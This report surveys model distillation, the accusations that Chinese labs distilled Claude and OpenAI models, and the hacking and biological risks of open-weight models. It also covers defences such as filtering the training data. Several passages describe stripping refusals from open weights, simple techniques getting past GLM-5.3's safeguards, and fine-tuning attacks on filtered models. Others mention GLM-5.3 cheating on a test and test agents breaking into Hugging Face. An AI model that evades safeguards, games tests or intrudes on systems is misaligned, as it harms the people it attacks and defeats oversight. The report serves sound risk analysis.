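Copying has limits. A follower that learned a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so they evidently still have a lot to find out for themselves. Leaders can also copy followers, particularly those that publish their work. OpenAI also recruits researchers from universities, even as it loses some to Mistral.

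### How distillation works

In distillation, a "student" model learns to match all the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" gives to the possible next tokens, and not just to predict the one that actually comes next. The training software measures the mismatch with this loss:

loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × ln of student's probability)

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose a text begins "The soup was too" and only three words can follow. The teacher gives "hot" a probability of 0.6, "salty" 0.3 and "cold" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The loss is:

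−(0.6 × ln 0.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.4) = 1.12

The loss is lowest, at 0.90, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. To get there, the software raises or lowers the student's score for each word in proportion to the target probability minus the student's own. The last column of the table shows what happens if the student's developer knows only that the teacher answered "hot". The target is then 1 for "hot" and 0 for the other words.

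| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push with all the probabilities | Push with only the answer "hot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| salty | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| cold | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

A student that sees all the teacher's probabilities learns from one example that "salty" is more likely than it had predicted. If it sees only the teacher's answer, the software mistakenly pushes "salty" down. These mistakes eventually cancel out, because the teacher answers "salty" 30% of the time and the average push is therefore the same as in the fourth column. But this takes many more answers.

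A closed model's API usually returns only text. A developer that trains on this text is doing ordinary fine-tuning on examples generated by another model. Epoch points out that this isn't strictly "distillation", though nearly everyone calls it that. A developer that has the other model's weights can also compute the probability it assigns to each possible next token. Training a new model to match those probabilities is simple only if both models divide text into the same tokens.

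Developers also distil their own models. Epoch AI has described this as one way frontier developers made their models smaller and cheaper to run. Meta distilled some Llama 4 models from a much larger model while that model was still being trained, so each smaller model was trained on as much data as the larger one. An outsider with API access could hardly distil a model this way.

### What a student learns

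DeepSeek tested distillation when it released R1 in January 2025. It fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples, mostly R1's own reasoning and answers. The table gives Epoch AI's summary of the results, in per cent.

| Model | Active parameters in billions | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (easier maths) | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
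| Qwen 32B | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student reached 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME. On GPQA it scored less than nine points above the 25% expected from guessing. The MATH scores may also be partly due to test questions that Qwen2.5 had already memorised.

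A student model can learn a way of working through a problem from a modest number of examples. Facts are harder to learn, because each one has to appear in the examples and the model has to be large enough to store them. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch assumes are distilled versions of larger ones, often do badly on tests that require a lot of knowledge. Epoch would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities.

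Examples alone aren't enough to train agents either. Lambert argues that a model that must reason in many different settings normally also needs large-scale reinforcement learning. A stronger model can help by writing the tasks or grading the attempts, but the smaller developer still has to build the software and pay for the training.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) claims that gains from distillation can spread to many subjects. The company says that student models in its own experiments got better at biology and hacking even when the training examples contained little about either. Anthropic has an interest in presenting distillation as dangerous, but the claim is plausible because careful step-by-step reasoning is useful in most subjects.

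### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch's best evidence comes from the Qwen student models. Without distillation, a developer would need several times as much pretraining compute to match their GPQA scores, and hundreds of times as much or more to match their MATH scores. Because these estimates differ so much, Epoch is suspicious of estimates based on a single test.

The savings are smaller in broader comparisons. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best fully open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so distillation reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, although the mini model probably has several times fewer parameters. That figure may understate the gap between them, because the mini model does considerably worse on some benchmarks.

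Epoch's "weak guess" is that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. If it shrinks the gap by a factor of four, the follower is behind by a factor of 2.5 instead of ten. Even if general progress cuts the compute needed by only a factor of three a year, the follower would then catch up in ten months instead of 25. This makes distillation the most convincing of Epoch's explanations for why followers stay so close, though the estimate is rough, and a distilled model that does well on benchmarks may do less well at other work.

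### Anthropic's accusations

The dispute is about distilling closed models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this kind of use. In September, Anthropic published larger figures for a later period.

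| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million (May to July) |

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Other companies had noticed some of the same activity on their own services.

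Anthropic's accusations are detailed, but it has published only its conclusions and not the account records, so nobody outside the company can check them. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and uses the accusations to argue for export controls. TechInformed noted in February that none of the three accused companies had responded publicly.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a model improved. Lambert suggests that an exchange might contain about 10,000 tokens. By that estimate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contain 1.5 billion tokens, less than the roughly four billion it used to train the Qwen students on R1's answers. The February figures are therefore poor evidence that DeepSeek succeeded because of Claude. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would contain 130 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks roughly that many could meaningfully improve a model's later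 training.

Alibaba's total would be 1.5 trillion tokens, but some of it may not have been training data, since Anthropic says Alibaba's engineers also used Claude to help build the company's training software. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic had earlier attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, or 640,000 a day. The rate rose to about 1.6 million a day in the later count of 151 million exchanges over three months.

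Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as their models' work. It counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in ten days. If this is right, some people who thought they were testing Kimi through Moonshot's API were testing Claude. Tests run on downloaded weights would not be affected.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

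On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the White House's top technology official, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of theft. "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable," he wrote (Reuters, 2026), but he did not say what the information was. The Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* quotes his further claim that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models.

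Several researchers objected, citing a lack of evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). On 27 July, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the charges baseless and a double standard, and argued that Chinese models were coming out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them (Chinese Ministry of Commerce, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026).

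The timing limits what Moonshot could have taken from Fable. Anthropic released Fable about five weeks before K3's launch, which is too short a time to train a model of K3's size from scratch but long enough to fine-tune one. Results from models fine-tuned on R1's outputs show that a few billion tokens of good reasoning can make a large difference at that stage. K3 could therefore be mostly Moonshot's own work and still have learned something from Fable.

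Anthropic's September report supports part of the American case. It describes Moonshot collecting Claude's answers for training from May to July, when K3 was nearing completion. However, its account of Moonshot mentions the older Opus models but not Fable. The report does say that one distillation case involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model.

OpenAI then made a similar accusation. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September, describes an attempt, starting in early July, to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked a core part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. In October, The Information, a technology news site, cited anonymous sources in reporting that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had relied heavily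 on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has published logs or training data that would confirm the story, and that Moonshot has previously denied building its models through distillation.

Two competing American companies have separately traced large campaigns to Moonshot, so it probably did collect closed models' answers on a large scale. There is far less evidence about how much those answers improved Kimi. No court has ruled on the allegations, so for now they are mainly about broken terms of service.

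Some people look for signs of distillation in the models' writing instead. They list the words and phrases that each model uses unusually often, then group models with similar habits into a family tree. One tree suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Epoch is unsure how much weight to give this evidence. A model can also pick up another model's habits simply by training on web pages, which contain a lot of text by popular models.

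### Attempts to prevent distillation

Closed developers now look for suspicious patterns of use, verify more of their customers, share information with each other and hide most of their models' reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) claims that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%.

If followers depended heavily on Claude, Anthropic's restrictions should make them fall further behind. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 days after the restrictions were announced, too soon to show any effect. IBTimes UK cites sources who say the restrictions drove Chinese developers to OpenAI's models, so one company's defences may not slow them down much.

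The surest way to protect a model from distillation is to keep it private. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which the public cannot use. But a company that keeps its best model private gives up most of the income it could earn by selling access to it.

### From the developer to the user

After a developer publishes its weights, other people and companies usually change the model before it reaches a user. One of R1's students shows how this works:

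1. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-32B on trillions of tokens and released the weights.
2. DeepSeek fine-tuned it on about four billion tokens from R1 and released the result.
3. Other people quantized DeepSeek's version to 4 bits per weight, which reduced it to 16 gigabytes.
4. Hosting companies offered it through their APIs, and individuals ran it on their own graphics cards.

R1 takes up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, while the student model fits on a 24-gigabyte graphics card once quantized. The student scored 72.6% on AIME, compared with R1's 79.8%. Someone with a gaming computer could therefore get most of R1's mathematical ability without dealing with Alibaba, DeepSeek or the person who quantized the model.

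Each step costs far less than the original training. Quantizing a model of this size takes a few hours at most and requires little or no training. Small companies and volunteers can therefore adapt a good model soon after its release, which partly explains why Hugging Face hosts so many derivatives.

The long chain also has disadvantages. A derivative inherits the base model's faults, and existing copies keep them even if the base developer later corrects the base model. A user of a hosted model may not know how many bits per weight the host uses or who fine-tuned the model. Many users never look at the weights. The American delivery company DoorDash gives "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6, according to DoorDash's chief technology officer (Fortune, 2026).

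### How soon frontier performance reaches home computers

According to its review of the year, Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier models of a year or less earlier. It compared them using two sets of exam-style questions (GPQA and MMLU), the Artificial Analysis index, and LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

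Small models improved partly through distillation and partly because developers trained them for longer. A 2022 DeepMind study, known as Chinchilla, found that about 20 training tokens per parameter made the best use of a training budget. But smaller models are cheaper to run, so a developer that expects many users will spend more on training to keep the model small. Epoch AI found that recent open-weight models used about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio of training data to parameters. Reflection went further, training Beam on more than 1,000 tokens per active parameter.

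Epoch had not repeated its consumer-hardware comparison by the end of October 2026, and it is doubtful whether the one-year lag still holds for all kinds of work. For it to hold in December 2026, a model that fits on a consumer graphics card would have to match the closed models of December 2025, such as GPT-5.2. In June, GLM-5.2 became the first open model to pass GPT-5.2 on the agent benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose. Its roughly 744 billion parameters take up 372 gigabytes at 4 bits each, more than 15 times the memory of a 24-gigabyte card.

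Smaller models have come fairly close to the large ones since then. In September, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored three points below GLM-5.3 on the Artificial Analysis index with about a sixth of the parameters. It needs 62.5 gigabytes of memory at 4-bit precision, which is too much for a consumer graphics card but fits on an expensive desktop computer with a lot of shared memory. The smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B fits on a consumer card.

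A one-year lag therefore still seems plausible for exam questions and short conversations. It is less likely for long jobs, because an agent must keep track of a lot of text, which also takes memory, and because small models know fewer facts.

### Reuse in the other direction

American developers also learn from open Chinese models. A frontier developer can read DeepSeek's papers like anyone else, and it has more compute to apply what it learns. It is hard to say how often this happens, because closed developers publish little about their methods. Epoch AI mentions suggestions that Anthropic may have trained on data from DeepSeek's models, but only as hearsay.

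The Chinese commerce ministry claims that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. It named none of them, so its claim has no more published evidence than the American claim it was answering. But there is at least one public case, Thinking Machines' use of Kimi K2.5 for Inkling. A developer that distils an open-weight model does not need fraudulent accounts, because it can run the model on its own servers.

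The White House's position allows for this reuse. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the Trump administration defended open-weight models in the same week that it accused Moonshot. According to the Chinese ministry, nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese models.

Some American companies build directly on Chinese weights, which saves them more than copying a method would. The clearest example is Cursor, which built its Composer models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot had trained on Claude's answers, then Composer, which Cursor used to compete with Anthropic, may also have inherited some of Claude's ability.

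## What dangers come with released weights?

Criminals can download an open-weight model too, and the developer then has no way to stop them. The clearest harm so far is fake sexual imagery of real people. Open models have also become good at breaking into computers, about six months after closed models did. The evidence on biological weapons is thinner and comes mostly from older models. Each danger depends on what people could already do without the model and on how well others can defend themselves.

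### What the developer gives up

A developer cannot recall released weights, because deleting the download page does not delete the copies other people have. Meta offered the first LLaMA only to approved applicants, but within about a week people were sharing the weights over peer-to-peer networks. As methods improve, someone may also connect an old model to better tools, or train it further, and make it more dangerous than it was when the developer tested it.

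The owner of a closed model can look for suspicious requests, ban the account that sent them and change the safeguards the same day. With an open model, whether anyone can do this depends on where the model runs. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) distinguishes private computers, rented servers, and services that host particular models. Nobody monitors a private computer, and a company that rents out servers usually does not know which models its customers are running. A hosting service knows which models it runs, so a developer could arrange for it to watch for misuse.

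Most people use the largest open models through such services, so the hosts could in principle see much of that use, but they don't seem to look very hard. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that they used GLM-5.3 for simulated attacks and no provider, including Z.ai, intervened. A careful criminal could avoid the hosts anyway, since GLM-5.3 fits on a single rented server with eight large chips.

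Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but this training only adjusts the weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. Removing refusals costs far less than training a model, and the model keeps most of its abilities. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic made a version of GLM-5.3 with weaker refusals that could still do most of its normal tasks.

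People also find ways around the safeguards on closed models, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release prevents misuse. But the owner of a closed model can fix a weakness for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open model can fix it only in future versions.

Supporters of open models point out that the same loss of control protects honest users. A security team that runs its own model does not lose it when a company changes its terms or a government restricts access, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Kapoor and colleagues add that when everyone relies on one model, its faults affect them all. They compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that affected a large share of the world's computers at once. Open models could reduce this danger because people can adapt them in different ways. But most of those people now start from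 Qwen models, so a fault in Qwen could also spread widely.

### How well open models can hack

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking skills. Researchers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest suited someone like a data analyst, and the hardest usually required at least ten years of security experience. The researchers also had each model attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours.

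| Open model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | simulated network | none (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | more than 7 |

AISI concludes that leading open models are four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. This estimate fits GLM-5.2 but understates the lag for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the simulated network than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was itself below the frontier.

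The simulated networks have no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real attack on a well-defended company would be harder. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and a determined attacker would. It is unclear why the models stopped where they did. They may have lacked the skill for the next step, or lost track of a long task.

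The open models were cheaper as well. At the developers' listed prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one run with Opus, although repeated runs help little if the model always gets stuck at the same place.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be similar to that of Opus 4.6. CAISI and AISI then tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards working attacks on 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. CAISI reports that K3 scored 32%, higher than GLM-5.2. According to The Decoder, the leading American models averaged 76.2%, far ahead of the best open model.

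Z.ai then trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench. These are Z.ai's own results, but they suggest that open models have caught up more in finding flaws than in exploiting them.

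Epoch AI's Cyber ECI measures hacking ability using the same method as Epoch AI's general index. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models and put it six to seven months behind the best closed models, a slightly longer lag than on most general tests.

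Combining many benchmarks makes the estimate less dependent on any one of them, but a benchmark score is still weak evidence of how often a model would succeed against a real target. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios in a test by the security company Irregular, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Ament and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet distributed, though similar attempts on Chrome failed.

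### Time to prepare

The lag between closed and open models may give defenders time to prepare. When a closed model gains a new hacking ability, its owner can offer it first to defenders, who use it to find and fix flaws in important software. By the time an open model has the same ability, attackers who download it should find fewer easy targets.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complicated exploits by itself, on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Instead, selected organisations used it for defence through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

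Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 4 September, 150 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, which might have suggested that open developers would need longer than usual to match it. AISI had warned in July that its estimate did not show whether open developers would repeat the jump.

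Fasano and colleagues' main evidence is ExploitBench. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Fasano and colleagues also cite CAISI, which independently found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

Epoch's broader index is less conclusive. Six to seven months before 4 September was February or early March, before Mythos Preview was announced. If Epoch instead counted back from its own analysis in mid-October, GLM-5.3 would be about level with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 has therefore matched Mythos Preview on one demanding test but may still trail it on others. Ament and colleagues note that Kimi K3.1 Pro looked stronger than GLM-5.3 in early results. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights are now public too, so defenders should probably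 assume that their head start over Mythos-level attackers has ended.

A five-month head start gives defenders enough time to fix a browser, but not every computer. Suppose they find a flaw in a hospital's software after one month, and its maker takes two months to fix it. If the hospital installs updates twice a year, it will take another three months on average to install the fix. By then six months will have passed, and the head start will have ended a month earlier.

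Defenders also cannot plan around a fixed number of months, because the lag has shortened since 2025 and could shorten again. Only defenders with access to the closed model benefit fully from the lag, while the others depend on software makers to pass on the fixes.

In a comment that traeai reproduces, Lambert calls GLM-5.3 another step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong hacking abilities. If he is right, keeping one model's weights private can only delay this, and the useful response is to prepare for open models with the same abilities. That is a good argument against relying on secrecy for long, but a weaker one for publishing immediately, because even a few months gave Glasswing's members time to find thousands of flaws.

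### What an open model adds

A model can be good at hacking without adding much danger, if attackers already have tools that work as well. Kapoor and colleagues therefore concentrate on marginal risk, the harm that an open release adds to what people could already do. They recommend six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
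3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models increase the risk, compared with existing tools or with a more restricted release.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the increase.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Some of the disagreement about open models arose because researchers had examined different steps. For example, a study showing that a model can describe a dangerous virus may not have checked whether the same description is on Wikipedia.

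They then worked through two cases themselves. In early 2024 they judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, since attackers already had good tools and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. But they found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images. People had long made these with Photoshop, but an open image model fine-tuned on a particular person makes it easy for a beginner. Many such models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can realistically withdraw them. Websites can remove the images and the fine-tuned models, but private messages are much harder to police.

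Hacking has changed since 2024, and GLM-5.3 is a good test of whether the earlier judgement still holds. A ransomware gang with ordinary technical skills that breaks into companies through unpatched flaws would gain more from GLM-5.3 than a government spy agency would, because the agency already employs experts.

Such gangs are already a large risk. They can buy tools and stolen access from other criminals, and some hackers have used closed models too. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), researchers can find many of the bugs Mythos finds without using it. Existing defences include software updates, several layers of network protection, and rewards for people who report flaws. Closed developers can also monitor how their models are used, but they can't monitor a gang that runs a model itself.

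How much GLM-5.3 adds depends on which model it is compared with. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks that required taking full control of a program, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time. If the comparison is with a closed model that the gang could actually use, GLM-5.3's weak safeguards may matter more than its added capability. Fasano and colleagues got past those safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests, and the same techniques failed against Claude.

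GLM-5.3 could also save the gang a lot of work. Anthropic's researchers used the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash to build an exploit from publicly known flaws with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing. A gang member might need longer to direct the model. But Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that gangs benefit most from private, inexpensive help with every stage of an attack, from breaking in to spreading across the network. On this view, a model can be useful to them without matching the best closed one. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that people on criminal forums were already discussing GLM-5.2 in June, which shows interest but not successful attacks.

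Some of the new risk is fairly easy to reduce. Firefox and Chrome now release weekly updates, and Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they can distribute them. Equipment that owners rarely update will remain vulnerable for much longer.

The low estimate from 2024 depended on two assumptions, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The first still holds for large companies that can use restricted closed models. The second looks doubtful now that an open model can build complete exploits. GLM-5.3's marginal risk is therefore probably no longer low for a gang like this one, although the evidence comes from tests rather than a count of real attacks.

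The framework can also miss gradual increases in risk. Suppose each new open model makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the previous one. Each release looks minor compared with the last, but after eight releases the chance of success has more than doubled (1.1⁸ = 2.14). An assessment should therefore also compare a new model with a fixed starting point, such as the tools available before any open model could write an exploit. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

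### Biological weapons

A model can write an entire computer attack, but making a biological weapon also takes laboratory work, so even good answers from a model may not help much. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the necessary information.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-equipped attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace and colleagues, reports that the resulting model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level in both subjects. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models of the time.

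This test was more realistic than checking whether the original model refuses dangerous requests, because an attacker would remove the refusals. But the result does not apply to newer models. In the same month, OpenAI took the precaution of treating its closed GPT-5 as "High" in biology. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores slightly above GPT-5 on Epoch's general index. The index does not specifically measure biological skill, but open models may well have reached a level that OpenAI considered risky.

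The best evidence on laboratory work comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus, using either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Of those with language models, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) of those without.

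So few participants succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. People with language models did better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers estimate that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely. The trial still suggests that mid-2025 models could not turn most beginners into competent virologists over a few weeks.

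According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models already outperform experts with PhDs at diagnosing laboratory problems. This is consistent with the trial's result, since a beginner may not notice a problem, describe it properly or have the manual skill to correct it. An experienced biologist might get more from the same model. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, open or closed, so the danger from current open models is largely unknown.

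A lag of a few months is also less useful against biological threats than against hacking. A browser company can distribute a fix within days, but developing, testing and manufacturing a new vaccine takes much longer. The possible harm is greater too, so weak evidence of danger deserves more attention than it would for most kinds of hacking.

### Do open models help attackers or defenders more?

Defenders use open models too. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. His company's business depends on open models, but its use of GLM-5.2 is still a real example of their use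 in defence.

Z.ai makes a similar case for GLM-5.3. According to Baptista and Chen, the company argues that small security teams and volunteer maintainers of open-source software should have advanced defensive tools, which a few closed developers would otherwise control. Project Glasswing could not include everyone who maintains important software. A small team can use GLM-5.3 to search its own code without asking Anthropic for access or sending the code to another company.

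Defenders can inspect their own source code, watch activity on their networks, and fix a flaw for all their users once they have found it. Kapoor and colleagues expected these advantages to help defenders use AI at least as well as attackers. But defenders have to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that works.

Henry Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, calls Delangue's claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both men may be right about different defenders. A software company with good engineers can use GLM-5.3 to find and fix flaws almost as quickly as attackers find them. A hospital with old equipment and a small IT department may be worse off even if it downloads the same model.

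Open release also lets many people look for dangers. AISI, CAISI, Epoch AI, Irregular and Anthropic have all tested Z.ai's models, and several of them published results that Z.ai might have preferred to keep quiet. Outsiders know much less about models that a company keeps to itself. However, most of this testing came after Z.ai published the weights. It can warn defenders and help improve the next model, but it cannot take GLM-5.3 back from people who have already downloaded it.

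## How can an open release be made safer, and do mid-sized developers do it?

A developer can make released weights harder to misuse, mainly by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Methods for locking a finished model work much less well, and none stops a determined person with suitable data. Few mid-sized developers report using any of these methods or publish tests of what their models can do with the safeguards removed. Government institutes do some of this testing, usually after the weights are public.

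### Filtering the training data

Teaching a model to refuse questions leaves the answers in its weights, and fine-tuning can bring them out again. Leaving a subject out of the training data keeps the model from learning those answers at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They filtered out text related to biological weapons for some of the models and left it in for another.

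A language model listed technical terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. A simple program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. The strictest filter removed everything flagged, including a lot of ordinary biology. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last part of the training data and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

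The usual test, WMDP-Bio, consists of multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

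They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Each step of this fine-tuning adjusts the weights once, based on 16 passages of 2,048 tokens:

305,000,000 ÷ (16 × 2,048) = about 9,300 steps

The filtered models resisted for the whole run of about 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. They also did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, though standard tests could miss smaller losses.

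The attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost $170 at an assumed $5 per chip-hour. Computing is therefore not much of an obstacle, but finding the right text may be. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would be harder to collect than this harmless substitute. A trained virologist would know where to look, but a beginner, who has more to gain from a model's help, probably would not.

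Filtering fails when somebody supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. An agent with a search engine could find such papers itself. The researchers reply that a person with the same search engine could read them too, so the model would add little. This argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a model that can combine 50 papers for someone who understands none of them.

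They also tried teaching a model false facts about biology, but this often raised its score on the test, perhaps by making it more familiar with the subject.

Nobody knows how well filtering would work on the largest open models, such as Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from each document, need stricter filters. It also reports that OpenAI's researchers found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss.

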